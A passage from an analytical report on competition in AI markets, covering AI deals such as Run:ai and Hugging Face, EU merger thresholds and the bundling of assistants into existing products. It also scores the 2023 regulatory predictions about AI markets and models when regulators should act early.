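Nvidia later used the same structure on a much larger scale. It paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, an AI chip maker, and hired Groq's top executives. The US Justice Department has been examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review, according to Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

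Large firms did buy up young rivals, as predicted, if deals for a start-up's staff and technology count as purchases. They should count, because the start-ups stopped being serious competitors. It is harder to show that the deals caused harm, because Adept and Inflection were already struggling to keep up with the cost of frontier models and might have stopped competing anyway. The Groq deal could turn out to be more important, because Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's, and Nvidia's customers have few good alternatives.

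### The Run:ai case

European merger law has a different gap, because the European Commission normally reviews a deal only if the companies' turnover is high enough. The main test requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each having more than €250 million in the EU. A second test has lower thresholds and more conditions, but it still requires at least two companies to have more than €100 million each in EU turnover.

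Neither test depends on the purchase price. A start-up with €50 million in European sales falls below both, whether the buyer pays €100 million or €10 billion. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because investors often value a young company for its researchers or technology long before it has many customers.

The Commission used to get round the problem by accepting cases from national authorities, even if those authorities had no power to review the deal. On 3 September 2024 the EU's top court stopped this in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina. Seven countries had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and all withdrew their requests after the judgment, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*.

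In 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software lets customers get more work out of their AI chips. According to EU Reporter, Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal fell below the EU merger thresholds. But Italy's competition authority has a "call-in" power to demand notification of small deals that may threaten competition. It used that power and then referred the case to the European Commission, which accepted it in October 2024 and approved the purchase without conditions that December.

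Nvidia sued anyway, asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the case. In its application, published by EUR-Lex, the company argues that the decision breached the Illumina judgment. At a hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to extend the Commission's powers without new legislation, according to *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told* (Boyce, 2026). The judges asked why the company had not challenged Italy's demand in the Italian courts.

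The court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The ruling won't affect the Run:ai purchase itself, as Foo noted when Nvidia brought the case, but it could decide whether the Commission can review similar small deals in future. Weil counted eight EU countries with call-in powers. Those countries could still use them if Nvidia wins, but each might have to review a global deal separately.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

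On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, the download site for open-weight models. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Despite its price, the deal would not meet the European Commission's turnover thresholds for merger review if Hugging Face's annual sales in the EU were below €100 million.

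US officials are already asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to the Reuters report that Stan summarises.

Nvidia could do this without removing anyone's model. Developers often accept the settings a site suggests, so Nvidia could make its own chips the easiest choice and leave versions for AMD's chips harder to find or slower to arrive. It could also rank its own open models higher. And it would see which models were becoming popular, and perhaps which chips people used to run them, before its competitors did.

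Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to continue supporting other suppliers of chips, cloud services and AI. Its power over the platform is also limited in practice, because model files are easy to copy and a developer who objects to the new owner can publish the same files elsewhere. It would be much harder, though, to move the community around the site or to change all the software that downloads models from it automatically.

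The deal closely resembles one that FTC staff warned about in 2023, in which a large firm with power over an essential input might acquire important applications and then "cut off rival access to core products". Their post also mentioned Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm for $40 billion, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022 after the FTC challenged it. Many of Nvidia's competitors relied on Arm's chip designs, much as many of them now rely on Hugging Face to reach developers.

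The first half of the staff's prediction has nearly come true, but Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet, and the second half cannot be judged until it does.

The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, may matter more. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language account of the Reuters story, that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. That would be tying, which means making the sale of one product depend on the purchase of another. Tying is especially effective in a shortage, because customers who badly need the scarce product will also take products they would otherwise buy elsewhere. The investigation is not evidence that Nvidia did this.

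### Assistants inside other products

Bundling was the easiest conduct to observe. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into its office software, Google put Gemini into search, Android and its own office software, and Meta put Meta AI into WhatsApp. By the end of 2025, each company faced at least one case over how it had done this.

The Microsoft case shows how bundling can hurt customers who never wanted an AI assistant, even without proof that a rival chatbot lost business. When Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions in Australia, it raised the annual price of the personal plan by 45%, from A$109 to A$159. Subscribers could keep the old plan without Copilot at the old price. Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million people by telling them about this option only if they began to cancel. Microsoft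 apologised and offered refunds.

WhatsApp is a clearer case of exclusion. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses to bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from the app starting in January 2026, while keeping its own assistant there. Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta AI's place in the app since July, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In March 2026 Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee.

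Meta can reasonably argue that it built the business service for shops and airlines, that chatbots put a heavy load on it, and that people can still open ChatGPT in its own app. But Meta could have addressed the load by charging a fee. The ban also protected Meta AI from comparison with better assistants inside an app that billions of people use. Italy's provisional order shows that the authority saw a serious risk of harm, but a final decision would have to establish more than that.

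Courts and regulators have paid particular attention to Google because it has used similar tactics before. According to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*, the EU's top court rejected Google's appeal against a 2018 decision on its Android licensing practices. In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for several products, including the Gemini app. In January 2026, the European Commission began specifying how Google must give rival assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

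Start-ups can benefit from exclusive distribution too. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, arguing that Apple had harmed competition by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's software. But OpenAI's position on the iPhone was not secure. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini models.

So far, bundling has brought in users more reliably than revenue. Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people used Meta AI every month, yet Meta was not among the leading model makers. In January 2026, Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats, equal to about 3% of its more than 450 million business subscriptions to office software, even though it already had contracts and sales teams in place with all of those customers. Businesses had to pay extra for Copilot, which suggests that a strong position in office software helps much less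 when customers have to decide separately to buy the AI product.

The FTC staff's claim that incumbents would link AI to their existing products *held*. Their suggestion that this would distort competition *partly held*, mainly because rivals lost WhatsApp as a way to reach users for a reason unrelated to the quality of their products. But the two model makers with the most revenue had no search engine, phone or office software of their own to bundle their models with. Google is most likely to change that, because it has both a leading model and several products that people open every day.

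## Which kinds of reasoning predicted well

The table collects the verdicts so far. Most of the claims come from the CMA and FTC staff. The rest come from the 2024 joint statement by four competition authorities, the leaked Google memo, Korinek and Vipra's work on natural monopoly, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each row gives a shortened version of the claim, without its original "may" or "could".

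| Claim | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers would depend on a few cloud providers | Bottleneck | Held |
| AI chips would stay scarce and concentrated | Bottleneck | Partly held |
| Cloud firms would favour themselves and their partners | Bottleneck | Partly held |
| Newcomers would lack data in specialised fields | Bottleneck | Partly held |
| A web index would become necessary | Bottleneck | Failed |
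| Private data would become necessary once public text ran out | Bottleneck | Cannot be scored |
| Copyright rulings would make data scarcer or dearer | Bottleneck | Cannot be scored |
| Proprietary data would become more important | Trend | Partly held |
| Larger models would restrict development to firms with infrastructure | Trend | Partly held |
| A few general models would meet most needs, and innovation would slow | Trend | Partly held |
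| Open models would close the quality gap | Trend | Partly held |
| Customers would not pay for closed models | Trend | Failed |
| Rising fixed costs would produce a monopoly | Trend | Cannot be scored |
| Firms would start open and close later | Analogy | Held |
| Incumbents would link AI to their existing products | Analogy | Held |
| Large firms would buy up young rivals | Analogy | Held |
| Bundling would distort competition | Analogy | Partly held |
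| Firms that closed their models would lock customers in | Analogy | Partly held |
| User data would keep the leader ahead | Analogy | Failed |
| Partnerships would co-opt independent rivals | Analogy | Failed |
| The owner of a key input would buy applications and cut off rivals | Analogy | Cannot be scored |
| Closed models would outperform open ones | Leaders stay ahead | Held |
| First movers would have an advantage | Leaders stay ahead | Partly held |
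| It was "hopeless" to compete with OpenAI | Leaders stay ahead | Partly held |
| Large technology firms would have an insurmountable advantage | Leaders stay ahead | Failed |
| Open models would lose their funding and stop being competitive | Leaders stay ahead | Failed |
| Nobody would catch the makers of the best 2025–26 models | Leaders stay ahead | Cannot be scored |
| The leader's own models would help it pull away | Leaders stay ahead | Cannot be scored |
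| Developers would exhaust good public text by September 2026 | Technical paper | Failed |
| Model collapse would keep synthetic data from being useful | Technical paper | Failed |
| Open models could compete without matching the best | Buyers' needs | Partly held |

Of the 31 claims, five held, 12 partly held, eight failed and six cannot be scored. If "held" counts as 1, "partly held" as a half and "failed" as 0, the claims based on analogy average 0.57. Those based on bottlenecks average 0.50, and those based on trends and on leaders keeping their lead both average 0.40. The two claims based on technical papers score 0. This ranking overstates how well analogy predicted, because its three successful predictions were among the easiest on the list.

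### Bottlenecks

Tracing a bottleneck means finding an input that everyone needs and few can supply, then estimating how long a new supplier would take to provide it. For chips and data centres this usually takes years, so the main suppliers of 2026 could already be identified in 2023.

This kind of reasoning worked better for predicting who would control an input than how much would be available. The supply of AI compute grew enormously, while the three largest cloud providers kept the same combined share of business spending.

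Forecasters also can't tell from bottleneck reasoning which firms will get through. The CMA expected the firms that already had infrastructure to get through, but a few that could raise enough money did too. Forecasters can also overlook a bottleneck, as both agencies did with electricity.

Data was a less reliable bottleneck than hardware, because people can copy text, find a substitute or pay someone to write more. That is why the claim about web indexes failed, although Jing makes a good case for watching it in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field* (2026). In 2023 Google introduced a setting that was supposed to let publishers stay in search while refusing AI training, but Jing argues that it did not really separate search from training.

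The European Commission opened an investigation into a related complaint in December 2025. It is examining whether Google used publishers' and YouTube creators' work on unfair terms while keeping rival developers from training on YouTube. If the complaints are right, Google gets good data more cheaply than its competitors, which would be a real advantage but would not make an index necessary.

### Trends

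A trend usually continues for as long as its cause does. The difficulty is choosing the right thing to measure.

The CMA used parameter counts to illustrate how models had grown. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had 354 million parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion about three years later, which is growth by a factor of about 11.4 a year. Extending that trend for five more years would have given a forecast of about 100 quadrillion parameters (530 billion × 11.4⁵), more than 30,000 times the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, one of the best open models of 2026. The CMA did not make this forecast, and it listed several reasons why models might shrink.

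Training compute was a much better basis for prediction than parameter count. It kept growing about fivefold a year because, when adding parameters stopped being the best use of compute, developers could use it to train on more data or for reinforcement learning.

Forecasters can also choose the right measure and extend it in the wrong way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to this mistake with test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling past 100%, so one common approach is to assume that the odds double instead:

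odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right. Start at 2%. A forecaster who adds two percentage points per period expects 12% after five periods and 20% after nine. One who doubles the odds expects about 40% and 91%.

FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was much more like the second case. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, about four and a half doublings of the odds in nine months. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

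Predictions based on trends were least accurate when an author added a commercial conclusion. The Google engineer was right that open models were improving quickly, but no one could infer from that how much customers would pay for a model that was three months ahead.

### Analogies with search and social media

Analogy with earlier markets should work well for predicting how companies behave, because many of the companies are the same. Microsoft, Google and Meta had large customer bases and a long record of adding new products to old ones, so it was reasonable to expect them to do the same with AI.

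The developments that FTC staff predicted had also already started. Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023, four months before the staff published their post, so predicting that such developments would continue took little foresight.

The analogy was much worse at predicting the effects of that conduct. Of the four claims about effects that can be scored, two failed and none held outright. Whether a practice harms competition depends on how the market works. Exclusive deals often stimulate competition, as the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out in its guide to the FTC post. The strong feedback loops and zero prices that protected the leaders in search were mostly missing from AI.

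Goldstein and Salib object to the comparison with social media for much the same reasons, but their argument is strongest for the models themselves. For products built on those models, the comparison may just have been made too early. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few companies could control agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant. An agent that has handled someone's affairs for two years has information about them that a competitor's agent would have to gather from scratch.

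There is already a little evidence of this kind of loyalty. A study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter found that customers often stayed with the first model that suited their work. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so customers elsewhere may be even more reluctant to move.

### Leaders who stay ahead

Assuming that the current leader will still lead next year is crude but often hard to beat over short periods. It works badly if the leader has to win its position again every few months.

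Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has an 80% chance of staying ahead each time the industry replaces its main assets. A cloud provider whose data centres last for years might face one such test in three years, so it has an 80% chance of still leading at the end. A model maker that has to replace its best model every six months faces six tests:

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

This may be why the same assumption held for cloud providers but failed for model developers. *FTC Says It's Watching AI Inputs For Competition Concerns* (Hickman, 2023) highlighted the FTC staff post's warning that companies could gain outsized power by entering the market earlier. OpenAI had the best start, but Anthropic still overtook it in revenue.

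The assumption also misled the CMA about open models. The CMA looked at the suppliers of 2023, and its discussion of open models did not mention the Chinese companies that later took the lead.

### Dates and limits from technical papers

A technical paper can give a regulator both a mechanism and a numerical estimate, which is rare. But a report that cites the estimate may leave out the assumptions it depends on, such as the narrow definition of good data behind the prediction that public text would run out within three years.

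The CMA was still right to consider such papers, because other research it cited was a good guide to the next three years. Research on scaling laws found that performance improved predictably with more compute and data, and another study found that a 70-billion-parameter model beat a much larger one.

The papers that aged badly were about limits. Besides the work on data exhaustion and model collapse, the CMA cited a study of "inverse scaling", in which larger models became less accurate on some tasks. Frontier developers kept increasing compute anyway and kept getting better results. Papers about limits probably aged badly partly because researchers can work on a limit once it is published. Hundreds of people had a strong incentive to get round the shortage of text, while nobody had an incentive to make scaling laws stop working. This pattern comes from only a handful of papers, though,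 and some limits are real.

### An indicator to watch

FTC staff expected the importance of compute as a barrier to depend partly on how good public base models were compared with private ones. This suggestion was useful because anyone could follow that gap and update their view, without having to forecast its size in 2023.

Researchers did follow it, and it was about three months on general tests in December 2026. Many companies could build products without training their own models, as the FTC staff's reasoning implied.

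But the small gap was a poor guide to how customers spent their money. According to Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter research, customers often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better, missing out on an estimated $24.8 billion in savings in 2025. Some may have had good reasons that test scores don't capture, such as reliability. Aoki's dashboard would help here because it shows switching alongside market power and entry.

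The indicator also became less complete. A base model is what pre-training produces, before fine-tuning. From 2024, much of the progress came from later training, so two companies with equally good base models could have very different products.

FTC staff also did not specify a threshold. If they had said, for example, that a gap of more than a year would make compute a serious barrier, their claim would have been as easy to check as a dated forecast and much less likely to depend on luck.

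### What other reviewers found

In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas analysed the generative AI market for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. They reviewed each part of that analysis in January 2026, in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026).

| Layer | Their view in March 2024 | Their view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No immediate problem | Concern slightly higher |
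| Compute | The most worrying layer | Still the most worrying |
| Models | "Winner-takes-most" | Much more competitive than expected |
| Products and services | Emerging risks | Concern higher; agents not fully foreseen |

Küsters and Kullas's results fit the pattern in the 2023 claims. Reasoning from bottlenecks worked for compute, but the assumption that OpenAI would largely keep its dominance in models was wrong. Their think tank describes itself as politically neutral and committed to free-market principles, but they assessed their own predictions and used no fixed scoring rule. Their admission that they were wrong about models deserves more trust than their claims of success because it went against their interest.

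The evidence for some of their successes is weaker than it looks. They say that Nvidia's dominance increased and put its share of AI chips at between 80% and 92%, but the upper figure comes from a report on add-in graphics cards for PCs, a different market. They also treat OpenAI's launch of apps inside ChatGPT as confirming their warning about app stores. The launch shows that OpenAI wanted to run an app store, but not that it gained any power over the companies selling through it.

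The surprise about models has better support. One of the figures cited for it, that Anthropic had 42% of the market for coding tools and OpenAI 21%, comes from research by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic's later revenue makes its lead in coding easy to believe.

*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), reaches the more sweeping conclusion that "durable market power and demonstrable competitive harm remain elusive". It evaluates other people's warnings, which its author had already called overstated more than a year earlier. It also aims to "push back" where necessary, so it is closer to one side's case than to a neutral review.

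ICLE is right that no monopoly in models had appeared. But its test is whether firms gained monopolistic control of key inputs or demonstrably harmed competition, and the agencies had mostly written about risks well short of that. Many of the claims that partly held would count as failures on ICLE's test. Harm is also hard to demonstrate where merger law kept authorities from examining a deal.

An earlier piece, ICLE's *DeepSeek Shows Why Regulators May Be Getting AI Wrong*, contrasted the Chinese company's success with warnings such as that of Andreas Mundt, head of Germany's competition authority, who feared "even deeper concentration of digital markets". DeepSeek's success is good evidence against the view that nobody could catch up with the leading models, but it has little bearing on who controls cloud computing, phones or search.

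By contrast, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, writes that Microsoft locked OpenAI into spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and giving up a share of its future revenue. That is a fair description of the deal, but both groups chose facts that suited them, and OpenAI later bought compute from Microsoft's rivals as well.

The OECD comes closer to this report's conclusions. It finds that companies have repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities, but it still considers the concentration of compute, data and skills a serious risk. It also expects first-mover advantages to grow, which is harder to reconcile with its finding about the lead.

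Todd's review covers AI progress, not market power. Todd looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, did worst. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader would have predicted well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18.

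Todd writes a newsletter about advanced AI and argued in March 2025 that it might well arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that AI was not overhyped suits Todd's earlier position. But Todd also lists personal errors, including giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a late-2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when this would happen was about 2054.

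A different set of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and its sample is tiny. Still, loud predictions are usually bold, so a list of them will make forecasters look too excited, while Todd's list of mostly numerical forecasts makes them look too cautious.

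### The size of demand

Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly AI revenue would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast pace, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for all frontier companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, is a rare one that may turn out too high.

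The CMA quoted a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the total addressable market would be $121 billion in 2027, which now looks low too. By autumn 2026 the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone was about $131 billion, and sales are normally smaller than the addressable market.

In 2023 the agencies wrote mostly about supply, meaning who had the data, chips and money, and much less about what would happen if customers brought in enough revenue to pay for all three. That revenue explains several of the verdicts. It kept fixed costs from outgrowing the market, gave investors a reason to fund companies without data centres, and helped OpenAI outgrow its exclusive deal with Microsoft.

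The agencies could hardly have predicted the figures, but they could have asked which of their conclusions would change if demand grew ten times faster than expected.

### How far the record can be trusted

The verdicts are not 25 separate tests, even though 25 of the claims can be scored. If n claims have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

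independent claims. With 25 claims and a correlation of 0.2, which is only an assumption, that comes to about four. The unexpected growth in revenue affected so many of the outcomes that the true correlation could easily be higher.

The results also depend on when the predictions are scored. A scorer working at the end of 2025 would probably have rated the claims about first movers and the exhaustion of public text more favorably. Some of the predicted dangers, such as a large company using a takeover to shut out rivals, may take much longer than three years to appear.

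Hindsight also affects the sorting, because many claims rest on more than one kind of reasoning and it is tempting to file a failure under a method that already looks bad. The claim about web indexes, for instance, is counted as a bottleneck but could count as an assumption that Google would stay ahead. Moving it would raise the average for bottlenecks from 0.50 to 0.63 and lower the average for leaders from 0.40 to 0.33, tripling the gap between them.

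## When to act before a market settles

The record is too small for a regulator to estimate how likely its next warning is to come true. The agencies had even less evidence in 2023, and they mostly collected information and waited.

### What the agencies did next

The CMA started with voluntary principles for the industry. *GenAI and Antitrust*, a 2025 article by Gilbert and Tremolada, two lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, lists them as continued access to inputs, a diversity of business models, enough choice between models, freedom to switch, fair dealing, and transparency about the risks and limits of what models produce. The principles gave companies some idea of what the CMA might ask about in an investigation. The agency also opened its inquiries into AI partnerships and kept watching the market.

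The CMA continues to monitor the AI market and says it may publish further updates "from time to time", though the timetable for its foundation model review has no entries after April 2024. It now lists investment, productivity and growth among its concerns, alongside consumers and competition. The UK government had pushed for this change. In January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business, and that May it formally asked the agency to give more weight to growth.

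In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC's casework changed less than this suggests. Küsters and Kullas reported in January 2026 that the FTC was still investigating Microsoft, including whether it had cut back its own AI research after partnering with OpenAI. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, mentions reports of a newer FTC investigation into Arm, which licenses chip designs to companies it has begun to compete with in data centres.

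Three of the four officials who signed the July 2024 joint statement had left their posts by the end of January 2025. Their promise to use their powers early did not bind their successors.

### Did any action rest on a failed claim?

The partnership inquiries came closest to doing harm by acting early on a wrong prediction. Authorities opened them partly because they feared that large firms would co-opt independent rivals, which did not happen to OpenAI or Anthropic. But no authority blocked or unwound any of these deals, so the companies lost mainly legal fees and management time.

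The failed predictions about data seem to have led to no orders. For example, no competition authority forced companies to share training text on the grounds that the public supply was running out.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with rivals, including AI services. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers on the Digital Markets Act, describes data as a "critical input for the development of alternative AI services". The measure needs a closer look because this description is close to two claims that failed for general-purpose models: that a web index would become necessary and that user data would keep the leader ahead.

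But the measure has other justifications. Google's duty to share search data comes from a law that the EU adopted in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots now use search to look up current information. The Commission would have a weak case only if it argued that rivals needed Google's data to train a good model.

### The cost of acting too early or too late

A regulator that acts early may prevent lasting harm or may interfere for nothing. Let p be the chance that a market will become locked in, H the harm that early action would then avert, and C the cost of acting needlessly. If the only choices are to act now or never, the agency should act when

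pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (H + C)

Suppose lock-in would do £10 billion of avoidable harm and needless action would cost £2 billion (both figures are invented). Acting now then has a positive expected value if the chance of lock-in is above 2/12, or about 17%. At 20%, the expected benefit is £2 billion and the expected cost is £1.6 billion, for a net gain of £0.4 billion.

An agency in this position should act even though it will probably turn out to be wrong. Over many such decisions, four out of five of its interventions would be unnecessary. A list of failed predictions therefore doesn't show that the warnings were unwise, unless the agencies did great harm by acting on them.

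Agencies can also wait for evidence and act later. Let r be the share of the harm that they could still avert after waiting, d the chance that the evidence reveals a real lock-in, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm. The value of waiting is

p × d × r × H − (1 − p) × f × C

The table uses the same invented stakes. The evidence is perfect in the second row. In the last two rows, it detects three-quarters of real lock-ins and gives a false alarm in a quarter of the other cases.

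| Choice | Harm still avoidable | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100% | £0.40 billion |
| Wait one year, perfect evidence | 70% | £1.40 billion |
| Wait one year, imperfect evidence | 70% | £0.65 billion |
| Wait four years, imperfect evidence | 30% | £0.05 billion |

Waiting a year is better than acting now, even when the evidence is unreliable, because the agency avoids most needless interventions. Waiting four years is worse than acting now because most of the damage is permanent by then.

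Among model makers, evidence came quickly and leads could be reversed. An official who worried about OpenAI's lead in 2023 but decided to wait would have seen Anthropic overtake it within three years. Waiting was less useful in cloud computing, where the three largest providers kept their combined share.

The chance of lock-in, p, is the hardest part to estimate, and three years is too short to see whether a company's position will last. In this example, though, an agency only needs to know whether p is clearly above or below one in six. It can lower that threshold by choosing a cheaper measure. If needless action cost only £0.2 billion, a 2% chance of lock-in would be enough to justify acting.

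### Early action and restraint

The main argument for acting early is that competition cases are slow. Küsters and Kullas estimate that a typical case takes three to five years, with several months to gather information, about 18 months for the core investigation, and another two years for a settlement or trial. In-depth EU merger reviews took more than 22 months on average in 2024. The AI market changes so fast that the conditions under investigation can easily disappear before a case ends.

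Slow procedures justify early action only when the problem is likely to outlast them. If officials had opened a case in 2023 about OpenAI's dominance in models, they might have been preparing their decision just as Anthropic took the lead.

The harm could also be larger than competition authorities usually assume. Küsters and Kullas describe a theoretical model by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, in which workers suffer twice. Cheap AI first displaces them and pushes down wages. An AI supplier with market power then raises its price enough to make goods more expensive, but not enough for employers to hire people back. The model is a reason to use a higher H, but it isn't evidence that a supplier will gain such power.

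Gilbert and Tremolada argue that enforcement should wait for specific evidence of behaviour that harms consumers, and that blocking partnerships could cut off money and computing power that start-ups need to challenge the leaders. Their view of partnerships has mostly held up, since money from cloud companies helped OpenAI and Anthropic become serious rivals to Google.

They were less careful about the deals themselves. They wrote that there were no reports of exclusivity that would restrict outsiders' access to the start-ups' models, although OpenAI's paid interface was exclusive to Microsoft's cloud. But they also mentioned in a footnote that the European Commission was examining exclusivity agreements between those two companies.

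A more basic problem with waiting for proof of harm is that the harm may be permanent by then. False alarms are also easier to count than missed opportunities. A company can add up what an investigation cost it, but nobody can list the start-ups that never found investors because a larger firm controlled the market.

Küsters and Kullas consider an objection based on the economist Friedrich Hayek's description of competition as a "discovery procedure". If competition reveals things nobody could have known beforehand, a regulator who steps in early may prevent the discovery. Küsters and Kullas reply that discovery needs open access to inputs. Model makers were able to surprise everyone because several could still get chips, data and staff, and that could change if control of the infrastructure kept tightening. This is a persuasive reason to look first at chips and cloud services. It is a weaker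 reason to intervene among model makers, which they also favour to some extent because brand loyalty may be steering customers towards expensive closed models.

### Faster monitoring and merger review

If waiting is valuable but long waits are harmful, the obvious improvement is for regulators to learn faster. Küsters and Kullas propose that the European Commission's competition department assess AI markets every month, with much of the work automated. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite a public dashboard by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face.

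The dashboard is a good demonstration but would be a poor basis for enforcement. It leaves out closed models, which earn most of the revenue. It also depends on data from a site that Nvidia has agreed to buy, so a regulator using it might get its evidence from a company it was investigating. Authorities would probably need legal powers to collect sales and capacity figures directly.

Küsters and Kullas also suggest a fast track for reviewing AI partnerships, perhaps with a rule that treats certain expensive deals as mergers unless the companies show otherwise. A threshold based on price would cover purchases of companies like Hugging Face, whose annual revenue Bologa puts at only $150 million. It might still miss some deals, since Germany has a price-based test and could not review Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

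Their third idea is an automatic trigger. Officials would measure concentration among the most powerful models every year, and a high enough result would allow the Commission to open a wider inquiry. This would save time arguing over whether to start one, but a simple trigger could lead officials to investigate the wrong thing.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its concentration index (HHI) exceeds 1,800. In 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google contributed about 1,300 to the index for cloud services, and the total was probably below 1,500. The index for models would have been above 1,800 unless companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had over 40% of revenue. A rule to act above 1,800 would therefore probably have applied to models, where the leader had just changed, but not to cloud services, where the same three companies had led throughout.

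Aoki, of Japan's competition authority and Hitotsubashi University, avoids this by including market mobility, switching and access to inputs among the six indices of the proposed dashboard. The table shows a simplified version with two invented scores, where 10 is the most worrying.

| Market | Concentration | Lack of mobility | Equal weights | 80% weight on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
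| Cloud | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Cloud services look more urgent with equal weights, but models look more urgent when concentration gets most of the weight. An agency could reduce the risk of manipulation by publishing its weights before it collects the data and explaining any later changes to them.

### Planning for several markets at once

A regulator can also look for measures that would help however the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

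| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
| Models remain different | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

In Generic AI, models resemble medicines whose patents have expired, and most of the value goes to companies that build applications. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. In Specialized Frontiers, there are many leaders, each with an advantage in its own field. In Big AI, the race for scale continues, and Gahntz argues that this is the only scenario in which the leading laboratories earn enough to justify their valuations.

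Different parts of the 2026 market fit different scenarios. Frontier models look most like Big AI, because they need enormous investment and customers pay a lot for models that are a few months ahead. Routine work looks more like Generic AI, because many open models can do it and followers have trained good ones cheaply.

Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four scenarios. Gahntz therefore recommends steps such as making it easier to switch cloud providers, requiring systems to work together, using public purchasing to support alternatives, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. These measures have a low C in the decision rule because they are useful even if the feared monopoly never forms.

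But these measures require companies to pay engineers to make their systems compatible, and a government that buys from a weaker supplier may get a worse product. Gahntz's scenarios also have no probabilities, a weakness they share with the CMA's 2023 scenarios. Chip suppliers win in every one of Gahntz's scenarios, so the method can't show what a government should do if chips become cheap and plentiful. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla but writes in a personal capacity.

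### The dispute over the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already allows action before harm is proven. It sets rules for "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), the DMA covered seven companies and 23 services in April 2026. The law lists the types of service it can cover, which include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not generative AI.

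Tech Policy Press reported in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the Commission decided to leave the list of services covered by the Digital Markets Act (DMA) unchanged for now. But the DMA already applies to AI features inside a covered service, such as an assistant built into a phone's operating system. The Commission is also considering whether some chatbots count as virtual assistants, which would bring them under the law without an amendment.

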